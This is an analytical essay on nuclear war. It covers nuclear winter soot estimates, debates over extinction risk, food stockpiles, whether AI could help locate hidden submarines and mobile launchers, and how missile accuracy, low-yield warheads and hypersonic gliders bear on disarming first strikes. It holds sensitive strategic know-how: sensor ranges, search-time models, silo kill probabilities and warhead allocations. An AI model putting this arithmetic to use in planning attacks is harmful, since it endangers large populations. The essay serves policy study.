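The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) did not choose between them. The study, which Congress requested, excluded fallout, and the committee did no modelling of its own. It proposed that future studies model wars of 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads, as well as a single detonation. These are much smaller than most of the wars in earlier research because the committee assumed that a country would use only half its stockpile and keep the rest to deter others. It found the greatest physical uncertainty in what would burn and what the fires would emit. It also noted that building materials have changed since the 1980s, so past city fires may be a poor guide to future ones.

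A panel that the United Nations set up in December 2024 will produce the next major assessment. It will report to the General Assembly in 2027 on the climatic, environmental and radiological effects of nuclear war, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. Robock and colleagues complain that no key American federal agency funds research on these questions.

### What would more warheads add?

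Soot depends on what burns as well as on the number of fires. Nuclear winter researchers estimate how many tonnes of soot would rise from each square kilometre of burning city from its population density, *P*:

soot = 0.18 × *P* + 130

A district with 10,000 people per square kilometre would produce about 1,930 tonnes of soot, and one with 1,000 people per square kilometre would produce about 310. As attackers move from crowded cities to suburbs, soot production declines more slowly than deaths do, because thinly populated districts still contain roads, warehouses and fuel. Even so, the first 510 warheads in a 2,000-warhead attack on China would produce half of the soot. The equivalent figures are 547 for Russia and 661 for the United States.

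A growing arsenal would eventually exceed what is needed to burn every city. By one estimate, the world has about 1.9 million square kilometres of urban land. In theory, 22,000 warheads could burn all of it if each burned 87 square kilometres and none of these areas overlapped. If four billion people lived there, the formula gives just under a billion tonnes of soot, about six times the amount in the worst famine scenario. A million warheads could add little more, except by burning forests or oilfields. The National Academies point out that the loss of sunlight may also level off once the smoke is thick enough, so six times the soot might not cause six times the cooling.

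The sceptics' estimates give a much lower total. Vasco Grilo, a researcher on global catastrophic risks, used a low and a high estimate of the soot reaching the stratosphere per kiloton, which differ by a factor of about 68. If the low one is right, burning every city with 22,000 warheads of 100 kilotons would put about 70 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere, less than a tenth of the formula's total. That would still be a disaster, worse than any of the Indian-Pakistani wars in the table. Grilo estimates that the world could still feed everyone with up to about 84 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere, but only if countries shared food equally, wasted none and gave all edible animal feed to people. Extrapolating the low estimate to a war this large is shaky, however, because thousands of large fires burning close together might lift soot more effectively than the single small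 explosions that Los Alamos modelled.

The dispute therefore affects how much the size of an arsenal matters. In the most pessimistic model, the largest war kills about 5.7 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the countries covered, through direct effects and famine together. Larger arsenals could raise that total by at most 18%, so they would reduce expected deaths if their greater deterrent effect made war just 15% less likely. If famine deaths are negligible, ten times as many warheads could more than double the toll, and the probability of war would have to fall by about 57% to offset this. These comparisons count only the people killed. Once most of humanity is at risk, the survivors' ability to recover may matter more than the exact number of deaths.

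### Could nuclear war cause human extinction?

In the article that Shulman commented on in 2020, Jeffrey Ladish estimated a less than 1% chance that a full-scale war with current arsenals would cause human extinction. He argued that blast could not reach everyone, because the warring states would have no reason to bomb most of Africa or South America, and that fallout would be patchy and short-lived. He considered nuclear winter the only remotely plausible cause of extinction, but expected some people near the equator to keep farming and others to survive on stored food. He also thought that the nuclear winter models were probably too pessimistic, and that military planners could avoid burning cities. The attack that Bush and Small modelled suggests that this may be difficult, because so many military targets are near cities.

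Some of Ladish's figures are rough. He calculated that 14,000 one-megaton warheads exploding at ground level could spread dangerous fallout over 112 million square kilometres, and compared this with 510 million square kilometres of land. But that is the area of the whole planet, including oceans. Land covers only about 149 million square kilometres. His conclusion still holds, because most real warheads are much smaller and their fallout would overlap, but the calculation is less reassuring about an arsenal 10 or 100 times the present size. Luke Oman, a co-author of one of the nuclear winter studies, put the chance of extinction between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 if a war produced 150 million tonnes of soot, which is much lower than Ladish's upper limit.

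Shulman agreed about current arsenals but argued that the chance could become much higher. States could build millions of warheads, especially if AI and robots made their economies much larger. They could also design weapons to produce more fallout. In an all-out war, they might release engineered diseases and swarms of drones at the same time, so that people who survived one weapon died from another.

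The strongest obstacle to extinction is that people live in many places that nobody has a military reason to attack, and more warheads alone wouldn't change that. Weapons designed for more fallout could make an area uninhabitable for months or years, which might let a state deny land to an enemy or threaten revenge after its own defeat. Russia has hinted that its Poseidon torpedo could have such a role. Ladish thought that covering the world with these weapons would cost as much as the largest existing arsenals and serve no military purpose. Great wealth would make the expense less of an obstacle, but it wouldn't supply a military purpose. Engineered diseases are a more serious addition because they could spread to neutral countries that nobody targeted. Most of the extra extinction risk in Shulman's scenario therefore seems to come from combining different kinds of weapons, and a state wouldn't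 need millions of warheads to start such a war.

In 2024 Grilo argued that people had greatly exaggerated the risk of extinction. He multiplied three numbers: a 1.31% chance each year that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war, a 4.22% chance that this leaves the world with too little food, and a one-in-a-million chance that such a shortage causes extinction. This gives an extinction risk of about 1 in 1.8 billion a year. He then combined that estimate with a lower one based on the death tolls of past wars and got about 1 in 170 billion.

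The third number is the weakest. Grilo based it on the typical mammal species lasting about a million years, but that lifespan is an average over all conditions and doesn't measure the chance of dying out during a famine that kills billions. Another critic replied that a best guess should average the possible values, weighted by how likely each is. If there is even a 1% chance that the right number is 1 in 1,000, the average is at least 1 in 100,000, ten times Grilo's figure. Grilo answered that uncertainty alone doesn't show that a risk is high, and that he had already allowed for unknown dangers.

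Even if larger arsenals meant that every nuclear war left the world short of food, Grilo's estimate would rise only 24-fold, to about 1 in 76 million a year, because the second of its three numbers would go from 4.22% to 100%. A much larger increase would require a higher third number, which engineered diseases or drones would affect. Grilo's estimate is for a war with today's weapons, so it can't be used to answer Shulman's argument about future ones.

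Shulman put the chance that nuclear weapons alone would directly cause human extinction by 2100 well below 0.1%. He told Grilo that most of the long-term harm from a nuclear war would be indirect. A war that wrecked Russia and the NATO countries could end international cooperation, weaken liberal democracy and leave China to dominate the development of very powerful AI. Shulman thought this would make a permanent dictatorship much more likely, even without a severe nuclear winter.

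Grilo replied that nobody has studied these effects carefully, and that there may be cheaper ways to reduce the risk of permanent dictatorship than preventing nuclear war. He said he would not be surprised if the chance of a nuclear war leading to such an outcome this century were below 1 in 100 million. That looks far too confident given how little research there is. Shulman's argument is more plausible, since large wars have often changed who governs and how, but he did not estimate the size of the effect. His argument also has little bearing on larger arsenals, because today's are already big enough to wreck the countries he named.

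### Would a richer world cope better?

Growth could pay for protection as well as warheads. The world now stores roughly nine months of food. If harvests after a war supplied a share *f* of what people needed, a stock that could feed everyone for *S* years on its own would last *S* / (1 − *f*) years. If harvests met half of people's needs, nine months of food would last 18 months, but the cooling might last a decade. People would need a five-year stock to get through ten such years.

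Storing five years of grain for everyone alive today would be expensive but not impossible. A person needs about 205 kilograms of grain a year to survive. At $250 a tonne, the supply would cost about $2.1 trillion before storage, or less than 2% of one year's world output. In an economy ten times larger, it would be less than 0.2%. The stock would also equal nearly three entire world cereal harvests, so countries would have to build it up over many years or grow much more grain.

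Alternative foods could reduce how much food people had to store. Researchers have studied seaweed, greenhouses, moving cold-tolerant crops towards the equator, and protein from microbes grown in tanks. Some of their models suggest that fast adaptation and continued trade could prevent most or even all famine deaths. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* examines diets based on such foods after a war that produces 150 million tonnes of soot, but warns that the results depend on how well industry, energy supplies and trade keep working. Robots could help by quickly building greenhouses, food factories and shelters, if people could still power and repair them.

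Rich economies also depend on more things that can fail. A farm that relies on imported fertiliser, satellite navigation and automatic machines may produce much less after a long blackout than one that never had them. If robots did nearly all the farm work, fewer people would know how to do it by hand. A richer city might also contain more flammable material. If growth doubled the amount per person, the part of the soot that depends on population would roughly double.

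Countries outside the war would probably benefit most from wealth, because their power stations and ports would still be standing. Poor countries that import food would be in the greatest danger if exporters stopped selling. Several governments restricted rice exports in 2007 and 2008, when the threat to supplies was tiny compared with a nuclear winter. Growth would protect poor importers only if they used it to build their own food reserves and production before a war.

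## Could AI find hidden submarines and mobile missiles?

Submarines and mobile launchers survive an attack mainly by hiding. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that technology was making it harder for states to hide and protect their arsenals. Lieber attributed this to "leaps in weapons accuracy and a revolution in remote sensing". He and Press wanted the United States to improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal. *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder and Pelopidas, 2019) replied that the article gave no technically valid basis for thinking American submarines were vulnerable. AI has made the dispute more pressing because it is good at finding faint patterns in large amounts of data.

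### A smaller search in peacetime

An attacker would have much less to search for if it struck by surprise. Pimpale points out that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime, and that most navies have only some of their missile submarines at sea. The garrisons and ports are in known places, so the attacker could target them as it would silos, and would then have to find only a handful of submarines.

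But the attacker would have to keep its preparations secret. Pimpale expects them to take months and involve several branches of the armed forces, and he considers coordination the biggest uncertainty. If word leaked, the defender could send its submarines to sea and its launchers onto the roads. It would probably do the same in a crisis, which is when leaders are most likely to consider striking first.

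### What sensors can detect underwater

Low-frequency sound can travel far through seawater, so sonar is still the main way to find submarines. Passive sonar picks up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller without revealing the searcher. But a single passive sensor shows only the direction of a sound, so the searcher has to manoeuvre or combine several sensors to work out the distance.

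Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, cites a Chinese estimate of how far away American passive sonar could detect submarines in the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 kilometres wide between the East China Sea and the Pacific:

| Sensor | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Array towed behind a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
| Large array on the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

Missile submarines on patrol usually move slowly, so the shorter ranges matter most. Conditions also vary widely, and background noise in the deep South China Sea can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. Even at their best, American seabed arrays could place a submarine only within a circle about 97 kilometres in radius, according to Finabel (2026), a European military cooperation body. That circle is about the size of Belgium, so aircraft or other submarines had to finish the search.

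Active sonar sends a pulse of sound and picks up the echo, so it can detect even a silent submarine. Pimpale puts the range of low-frequency active sonar at 50–100 kilometres. However, a submarine can usually detect the pulse from much further away than the searcher can detect the echo, which gives the submarine time to move away.

A submarine's steel hull also disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. Aircraft and ships can measure this disturbance from about a kilometre away. The signal falls with the cube of the distance, so a sensor must be about 216 times as sensitive to work at 6 kilometres as at one. Chinese researchers have developed a detector that might have that range, but its operators would still need a good idea of where the submarine was.

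Satellites could in theory search whole oceans. Radar works by day or night and through cloud, and can pick up the disturbance a submarine leaves on the surface, but a boat moving slowly at depth leaves very little. Laser sensors can detect submarines down to about 200 metres, and Pimpale reports that China is trying to reach 500. But clouds block the lasers, and they cover between 50% and 80% of the Taiwan Strait. An attacker could wait for a clear day, as Pimpale suggests, but would rarely find clear sky over every submarine at once. If each of five widely separated submarines had a 35% chance of being under clear sky, all five would be exposed only 0.5% of the time, or about two days a year. Neither radar nor lasers can find a submarine under sea ice.

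Pimpale also considers neutrinos, particles that every nuclear reactor gives off and that no shielding can stop. They pass through detectors just as easily, which is why one detector in Japan uses 50,000 tonnes of water. A detector with a target of only 3 kilograms has now picked up neutrinos from a reactor, but the number reaching a detector falls with the square of the distance. Quantum effects might solve this problem, though Pimpale accepts that they are speculative.

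Underwater drones could follow a submarine after something else had found it. They tend to run out of power, so one drone would have to hand over the pursuit to another. Stefanick assumes that they could signal to each other over 10 kilometres, which he thinks is too far to stay secret. At that range, a navy would need one drone for every 100 square kilometres, or 100,000 to cover 10 million square kilometres, plus many more in transit or under repair. Pimpale hopes that small nuclear power sources could keep drones at sea for longer. Stefanick replies that a quiet nuclear drone would cost nearly as much as a crewed submarine, and that the number needed depends on how far drones can communicate. If they could communicate secretly over 100 kilometres, 1,000 would be enough.

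### What AI could add

AI could help most by combining weak signals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a navy is looking for ten submarines in 10 million square kilometres of ocean, which it divides into squares of one square kilometre. Its sensor detects a submarine 99% of the time and gives a false alarm in one empty square out of 10,000. Each sweep would find about ten submarines but produce 1,000 false alarms, so only 1% of the alarms would be real. If the navy added a second, unrelated sensor of the same quality and counted only the squares where both gave an alarm, it would find 98% of the submarines and expect only 0.1 false alarms per sweep.

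Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the most plausible route to detection would be for AI to combine sonar, magnetic readings, satellite radar, intercepted signals and reports from spies. Pimpale adds that most of the necessary improvements are in software, where AI-assisted research can move fastest.

However, the example assumes very good sensors. If each sensor detected a slow, deep submarine only 10% of the time, both would detect it only 1% of the time. The example also assumes the sensors make unrelated mistakes, but a decoy that copied a submarine's sound and magnetic field would fool both. AI could do better than this simple rule by weighing faint evidence from many sensors over time, but it can't recover information that never reached them. Stefanick notes that too many false alarms can make tracking programs lose their targets, even with unlimited computing power. The neural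 networks in published tests still do worse as a submarine's noise becomes fainter relative to the background.

*Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'* (Sanchez, 2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, new sonar and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection, and only gradually. Sanchez considers it highly unlikely that these technologies will threaten missile submarines in the coming decades. Faster AI research makes forecasts that far ahead less certain, but it won't change how sound, light and magnetism behave in seawater.

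### How long would a search take?

Stefanick worked through an example that favours the searching side. Five missile submarines patrol 3 million square kilometres, roughly the area he assumes for either Russia's or China's submarines. Each stays within its own area of 600,000 square kilometres, and the United States knows the boundaries. Two American attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, search each area at 10 kilometres an hour. They detect everything within 10 kilometres on either side, with no false alarms and no interference from the enemy.

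Each hunter sweeps 200 square kilometres an hour, so two of them need about 63 days to cover the area once. That would be enough to find a submarine that stayed still. A moving one can slip into water that the hunters have already searched. The chance of having found it after a time *t* then roughly follows the standard formula for a random search:

*P* = 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*)

Here *T* is the time needed to cover the area once. The chance of finding a given target reaches 95% after about 180 days. The chance of having found all five is only about 10% after 60 days, and 77% after about 180 days.

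If AI tripled the range at which the hunters could detect a submarine, they would need 60 days instead of 180. That would help a navy a lot in a long war, but to reach the same confidence in one day, the hunters would have to search about 180 times as fast as they could at the original range. They would also have to follow each submarine they found until they had found the rest.

In practice, hunters would face opposition because Russia and China keep their missile submarines near home, where they can use aircraft, mines, seabed sensors and attack submarines against intruders. If the defenders find hunters at three times the rate at which hunters find missile submarines, the defenders have a 75% chance of making the first detection. A missile submarine can also lead a pursuer past friendly sensors. Russia is developing an underwater drone, Surrogat, that can imitate a submarine and has an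 advertised range of about 1,400 kilometres.

American missile submarines have little need for such protection. They patrol an area about ten times as large, so the same search would take around five years.

### How could an attacker track mobile launchers?

Mobile launchers are easier to detect than submarines, because commercial radar satellites can already image moving objects the size of a truck. It is much harder to track all the launchers deep inside enemy territory for long enough to hit them.

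According to Pimpale, radar satellites now pass over a given region about once every 30 minutes. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be up to 20 kilometres away by the next pass, somewhere in an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If satellites passed every two minutes, the area would be less than 6 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would reduce both areas. But the launcher can keep moving while the attacker's missile is in the air. Even during a ten-minute flight, it could travel almost 7 kilometres and be anywhere in an area of about 140 square kilometres.

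Winter-Levy explains that in most public models of an attack on mobile missiles, the attacker fires nuclear warheads at the whole area where the launchers might be. AI could greatly reduce the number of warheads needed by narrowing the search. It could also sort through images faster than human analysts, who already receive more than they can examine. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training AI to recognize them.

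Besides using satellites, an enemy could find a launcher by tracking the people who guard and operate it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) notes that mobile missiles need guards with their own vehicles, and that most countries keep the warhead crew separate from the launch crew. These groups have to communicate, and an enemy could intercept their messages or follow their vehicles through hacked security cameras and mobile phones.

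In *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald simulated radar satellites tracking mobile launchers, as part of a 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT. He found that an attacker would need at least 50 satellites, costing a few hundred billion dollars in total. Prices could plausibly fall two- to threefold by the mid-2030s, which would reduce a cost of $300 billion to $100–150 billion. The United States could afford that over several years. Pimpale thinks the United States could build a constellation with continuous coverage today, even without better AI. The country plans a 2028 launch for the first satellites of a new system to track moving vehicles.

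The owner of the launchers could respond much more cheaply. Metal mesh over a road blocks radar, and a layer of opaque cloth blocks cameras. Pimpale thinks a state could cover remote government roads with both within weeks or months. The attacker might then use satellite lasers that detect exhaust gas leaking through the mesh, though nobody has yet built one sensitive enough to find a single truck. The owner could then seal and ventilate the covered roads, or redesign the launchers to run on electricity. By then the launchers would be moving around an expensive fixed network, much like the ones the United States considered and rejected for its MX missile in the 1980s.

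A country can also protect its launchers in simpler ways. It can move them at night or under cloud, or use deep valleys where mountains block the radar. It can jam the radar or send out decoy trucks, although decoys also need crews and fuel. In a war it could attack the satellites, and Nikita Lalwani notes that even a temporary gap in coverage would give launchers time to move.

MacDonald concluded that such countermeasures make radar satellites unlikely to seriously threaten mobile missiles. Li's *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007) found that simple measures might defeat an American radar system, but that China's launchers could still be vulnerable because the American arsenal was so large. The launchers would be in most danger when an attacker had deployed a good tracking system but their owner had not yet built the tunnels and decoys.

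### Finding every one

An attacker that finds most of an enemy's launchers may still lose its cities to the rest. If it has a 95% chance of finding each launcher, independently of the others, its chance of finding all of them is about 60% for 10 launchers (0.95^10) and 0.6% for 100.

| Chance of finding each launcher | Chance of finding all 10 | Chance of finding all 100 | Average number missed out of 100 |
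|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 10 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 5 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

Submarines are fewer, but missing one is worse, because each American boat carries 80 to 100 warheads.

However, the searches probably wouldn't be independent. A decoy that fools one radar satellite may fool all the others of the same design, and one storm can hide many launchers. But if all the launchers used the same radio network, an attacker that broke into it might locate every one.

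Suppose that nine times out of ten the search finds each launcher with 99.9% probability, but jamming or a new decoy cuts this to 51% the rest of the time. The average is still 95%. The chance of finding all 100 launchers rises from 0.6% to about 81%, because the misses now tend to happen together. But when the search does fail, about 49 launchers survive instead of five.

Whether the shared weakness helps the attacker depends on how many surviving launchers it can cope with. If its missile defences could reliably stop ten missiles, and each launcher carried one, the attacker would escape retaliation about 99% of the time with independent searches, but only 90% of the time with the shared weakness. An attacker with no defences would prefer the shared weakness, because it needs to find every launcher. Either attacker would have to know how its sensors might fail, and it couldn't learn this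 by practising on one or two launchers at a time.

### American tracking of Soviet submarines

The Cold War is the best historical test of what happens when one state becomes much better at finding another's submarines. Early Soviet submarine missiles had a short range, so boats from the western Soviet Union had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten the United States. The US Navy placed underwater microphones along such routes, forming a network called the Sound Surveillance System. The network used a layer of the ocean where temperature and pressure bend sound back and forth, which lets the sound travel hundreds of miles. It gave a submarine's rough position, and aircraft and attack submarines then closed in.

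Long and Green's *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* shows that the United States tracked Soviet submarines remarkably well during the Cold War. American submarines followed some Soviet boats for their whole patrol. In 1970 alone, they collided at least three times with submarines they were trailing. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the 1980s, later said that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

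The Soviet Union took years to respond, partly because it didn't know how noisy its submarines were. *Is America's Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End?*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSBA, reports that the Soviets learned this from a spy ring led by John Walker and then obtained technology to make their boats quieter. Longer-range missiles also let Soviet submarines stay in protected waters near home. The United States followed them there, using towed microphones and tapping undersea cables, so its advantage outlasted the first Soviet countermeasures.

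That advantage has since shrunk. In 2018 a retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress that Chinese missile submarines were too quiet for the navy to be highly certain of finding them once a crisis began. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to search with. It had 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in 2022.

This history partly supports Pimpale, who argues that an attacker would gain most from a tracking system its rival didn't know about. It also shows that outside experts can be too sceptical. In the 1950s many analysts thought the United States could not find Soviet air bases, but its intelligence services were learning about them by questioning people who had returned from the Soviet Union, eventually more than 300,000 of them. Today's public studies may also underestimate secret capabilities.

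But good tracking did not lead to an American attack. Winter-Levy believes the United States could never have destroyed the whole Soviet arsenal at once, while Long and Green take no position on this. The Soviet Union also had missiles in silos, and from the 1960s it could launch them within minutes in a crisis. The case is a poor guide to the risk for American submarines today, because they are much quieter than the early Soviet boats and have direct access to two oceans.

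### Does AI help the hiders as much?

AI should help both those hiding submarines and those hunting them, but Stefanick argues that the hider can use it more easily near its own coast. Fixed sensors there can record the sea continuously, which gives AI far more data on the normal background than a distant hunter could collect. Drones can recharge nearby, and they can use loud active sonar because they don't need to stay hidden. AI can also create convincing decoy signals, though Stefanick thinks this would be only a modest improvement because playing a recording of a real submarine can already mislead a hunter.

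China is investing heavily in finding submarines. *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026) calls its undersea programme arguably the most consequential expansion of undersea military power since the Cold War. *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* (Graham and Singer) describes five layers of sensors, from the seabed to space, meant to expose American and allied submarines. Near China, this network would help protect Chinese missile submarines by finding the attack submarines that hunt them. It would threaten American missile submarines only if China could extend it across much of the open ocean. Stefanick expects that the United States would see such a system being built and could jam or deceive it.

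Pimpale accepts that Stefanick may be right if both sides advance at the same pace. He worries more about a state with a large AI lead, which he estimates could build a system for finding submarines in two to four years, while a new class of submarine would take at least five to seven. This timing gap is the strongest part of his case, but the defender wouldn't have to wait for new submarines. It could send its existing ones deeper or under ice, slow them down, buy decoys and keep more of them at sea.

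On present evidence, mobile missile launchers without tunnels or decoys are the most exposed. For a year or two, AI could plausibly help an attacker find nearly all of them. Missile submarines in Russian and Chinese home waters are safer, but a state with a large AI lead might threaten them for a time. American submarines in the open ocean are likely to remain secure unless someone discovers a new way to detect them.

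### Fear without proof

A state can lose confidence in its deterrent long before its rival is ready to attack. In the example of 100 launchers, an attacker with a 95% chance of finding each one still has a 99.4% chance of missing at least one, which should be enough to stop a cautious leader. But from the same figures, the owner can expect only five launchers to survive, and it may doubt that their missiles would get past the attacker's defences.

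Secrecy makes this worse because a country with hidden weapons can't test its rival's sensors. If it knows how long the Soviet Union overlooked how noisy its own submarines were, it may assume its rival can find its weapons. China strongly objected when the United States deployed THAAD, a missile defence system, in South Korea to protect against North Korean missiles. Pimpale explains that China feared the system might help the United States tell Chinese warheads from decoys. He expects a network of radar or laser satellites could provoke a similar reaction, even if it had a genuine civilian use.

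A government that loses faith in its submarines might keep its mobile launchers on patrol in peacetime. An attacker could no longer count on finding the launchers in their garrisons, so a surprise strike would be harder. But crews would be moving nuclear missiles along roads every day, which would create more chances for an accident, a theft or a misunderstood order.

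## How could AI and robotics change the weapons that carry out a strike?

After locating a nuclear missile, an attacker still has to destroy it before the owner can fire it. The attacker's chance of success depends on the accuracy, speed and number of its weapons. Silos have lost the most protection, because missiles are now accurate enough to land almost on top of them.

### Accuracy and missile silos

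Analysts usually measure a missile's accuracy by its circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the aim point in which half of its warheads would land. They compare this with the lethal radius, the greatest distance at which the explosion would still destroy the target. *Notes on Firing Theory*, from the US Naval Postgraduate School, includes the standard formula for the chance that one warhead destroys its target:

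*P* = 1 − 0.5^(*R*²/*C*²)

Here *R* is the lethal radius and *C* is the CEP. With an illustrative lethal radius of 200 metres, the formula gives these results:

| CEP | One warhead that always works | One warhead that works 90% of the time | Two such warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 metres | 19% | 17% | 32% |
| 180 metres | 57.5% | 52% | 77% |
| 90 metres | 97% | 87% | 98% |
| 45 metres | Over 99.9% | 90% | 99% |

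Halving the CEP from 180 to 90 metres destroys many more silos. Halving it again adds little, because warheads failing in flight already account for most of the surviving silos. Increasing the yield is much less effective than improving accuracy, since the lethal radius grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, and doubling that radius takes about eight times the explosive power.

In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance in 2017. They attribute the rise to better guidance and knowledge of the submarine's position. By the formula, the ratio of lethal radius to CEP must have grown at least fivefold.

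Land-based missiles were already more accurate than submarine missiles. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, cites Lieber and Press's figures that about a quarter of American ICBM warheads would have missed a silo in 1985, compared with nearly all submarine warheads. Pimpale mentions a secret 1983 American study that found the new MX missiles might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos under generous assumptions.

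Greater accuracy also makes it easier to send several warheads at one silo. An exploding warhead can destroy or deflect the next one to arrive, which planners call fratricide. Lieber and Press argue that fratricide hardly matters once warheads stop missing, because a second warhead is then needed only if the first fails to explode.

Suppose an attacker faces 200 silos, and each warhead has an independent 90% chance of destroying its target. One warhead per silo would leave 20 missiles on average. Two per silo would leave two on average, with a 13% chance of leaving none. Three per silo would raise that chance to 82%, but the attacker would need 600 warheads.

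Harder silos would help only until enemy missiles become accurate enough. *Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles and Their Role in Future Nuclear Forces* (Evans and Schwalbe, 2017) found that they bring major benefits until the enemy's CEP falls below 150 feet (about 46 metres), after which the benefits decline rapidly.

These calculations assume that the missiles are still in their silos when the warheads arrive. But the country under attack could launch its missiles on warning instead of waiting out the attack. Leitenberg (2026), a reissue of a 1985 study, lists this choice among the factors that determine whether a counterforce strike works.

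The formula also assumes that misses scatter evenly around the target. A mistake in the guidance software could make every warhead miss in the same direction. With a CEP of 90 metres and a lethal radius of 200 metres, a shared 100-metre error would cut each warhead's chance of destroying its silo from 97% to about 85%. Even with two perfectly reliable warheads for each of 200 silos, about five missiles would survive on average, instead of almost none. Flight tests can reveal such errors, but no state has practised firing hundreds of missiles at another country's silos.

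### Would low-yield strikes kill fewer people?

An attacker with very accurate missiles can destroy a silo with smaller warheads, exploded high enough above the ground to avoid most of the fallout. *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (Lieber and Press, 2016) calls this the most surprising consequence of better accuracy, because it breaks the old link between using nuclear weapons and mass slaughter.

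Pimpale cites a 1986 simulation of a Soviet attack on the United States to show how much difference this could make. In that simulation, half-megaton ground-level explosions at the silos killed 100,000 to 200,000 people immediately and 2.2 to 14.9 million through fallout. He calculates that a 5-kiloton warhead could destroy a silo with a CEP of 50 metres, and a 0.3-kiloton warhead could do so with a CEP of 10 to 15 metres. Some short- and medium-range missiles already achieve 50 metres, but no ICBM does. His estimate of tens of thousands of deaths depends on the 0.3-kiloton warhead.

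But other targets are closer to cities than most silos are. In the same simulation, attacks on bomber bases killed another 4.2 to 6.7 million people immediately. The attacker would also have to use small weapons against bomber bases and submarine ports to keep the death toll in the tens of thousands.

Small warheads also leave less room for error. If the lethal radius is 50 metres instead of 200, a 100-metre error shared by all the warheads would make almost all of them miss, even if they were otherwise accurate. An attacker that wanted to be sure of destroying the silos might therefore choose larger weapons and accept more deaths.

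Lieber and Press use a similar argument against relying on conventional bombs. The most powerful American conventional bomb has the force of 3 to 5 tons of TNT, while the smallest American nuclear weapon has the force of about 300 tons. A conventional bomb has to hit a silo directly, and jamming or even bad weather could spoil its aim. Ludvik counters that modern conventional weapons can destroy silos. He thinks they may be the greater long-term threat, because leaders who considered attacking a rival's nuclear forces in past crises strongly preferred to use conventional weapons.

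*The Deliberate Employment of United States Nuclear Weapons* (Press, 2022) considers how the choice between nuclear and conventional weapons might arise in a war with North Korea. The United States and South Korea would much rather use conventional weapons, but they would have to destroy several dozen nuclear sites almost simultaneously. Destroying 75% of the sites would be a failure if North Korea then fired missiles held at the others. Planners might therefore recommend nuclear weapons for the hardest targets, and a low expected death toll would make that advice easier to accept.

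Even if a disarming strike would kill fewer people, an attacker would still have reasons for restraint. Ludvik notes that no past crisis between a small nuclear power and a state capable of disarming it ended in a disarming strike, and he credits conventional deterrence, alliances, norms and geography. An attacker would also have to trust its estimate of the death toll and believe that none of its own cities would be hit in retaliation.

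### Do hypersonic weapons make a first strike easier?

Hypersonic weapons fly long distances through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. The main nuclear type is the boost-glide vehicle, which a ballistic missile carries into space. It soon re-enters the atmosphere and glides to its target at an altitude of 40 to 50 kilometres. General John Hyten, a senior American commander, told senators in 2019 that such a weapon might arrive in half the time a ballistic missile takes, or less.

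Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, found a much smaller advantage for gliders. A glider takes about 19 minutes to fly 6,000 kilometres, and an ordinary ballistic warhead takes about 25. Over 8,500 kilometres, the times are 28 and 31 minutes. ICBMs can reach 20 times the speed of sound, and on a flatter path than usual their warheads would arrive 2 to 4 minutes before a glider. States have faced the possibility of such an attack for about 60 years.

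Manoeuvrable warheads aren't new either. In the 1980s the United States deployed the Pershing II, a medium-range missile with a warhead that could steer during its final descent. Such warheads can change course by hundreds of kilometres, but only in the last minute of flight. Gliders can turn earlier and further, so they can avoid flying over a third country, and the victim needs longer to work out where they are going. A strike on an isolated factory might look like an attack on the capital. Fetter and Sankaran point out that this uncertainty is dangerous mainly if the victim retaliates before anything has landed, and that it might instead give leaders a reason to wait.

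Gliders delay detection by radar because they fly low. Satellites would detect the launch and the glider's hot surface, but American rules require radar confirmation before the president can launch ICBMs on warning. In an attack from Dombarovsky in Russia on the silos at Minot in North Dakota, a glider would leave the president about 2 minutes to decide after confirmation, compared with 14 for an ordinary warhead. The United States could relax the rule and accept confirmation from a second set of satellites.

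Russia would also need hundreds of gliders to threaten all 400 American silos, and gliders are heavy. According to Pimpale, Russia's Sarmat missile can carry 16 ordinary warheads or 3 gliders. To aim two weapons at every silo, Russia would need 50 Sarmats with ordinary warheads or 267 with gliders.

The main reason to build gliders is probably to get past missile defences, since the interceptors that protect the United States can't hit anything below about 100 kilometres. Getting past defences helps a state retaliate after an attack, so Fetter and Sankaran conclude that gliders should strengthen deterrence.

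Submarine-launched missiles are a more serious threat to silos. Pimpale estimates that a submarine near the coast could hit inland targets in under 10 minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and order retaliation. Submarines could get close in 1985 too, but their warheads would rarely have destroyed a silo. The warheads can now both arrive quickly and hit accurately, and that combination matters more than the few minutes a glider saves.

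Even so, such a strike would be hard to arrange. An American submarine can carry at most 160 warheads, so attacking 300 Chinese silos with two warheads each would take at least four fully loaded submarines. All of them would have to approach a defended coast undetected.

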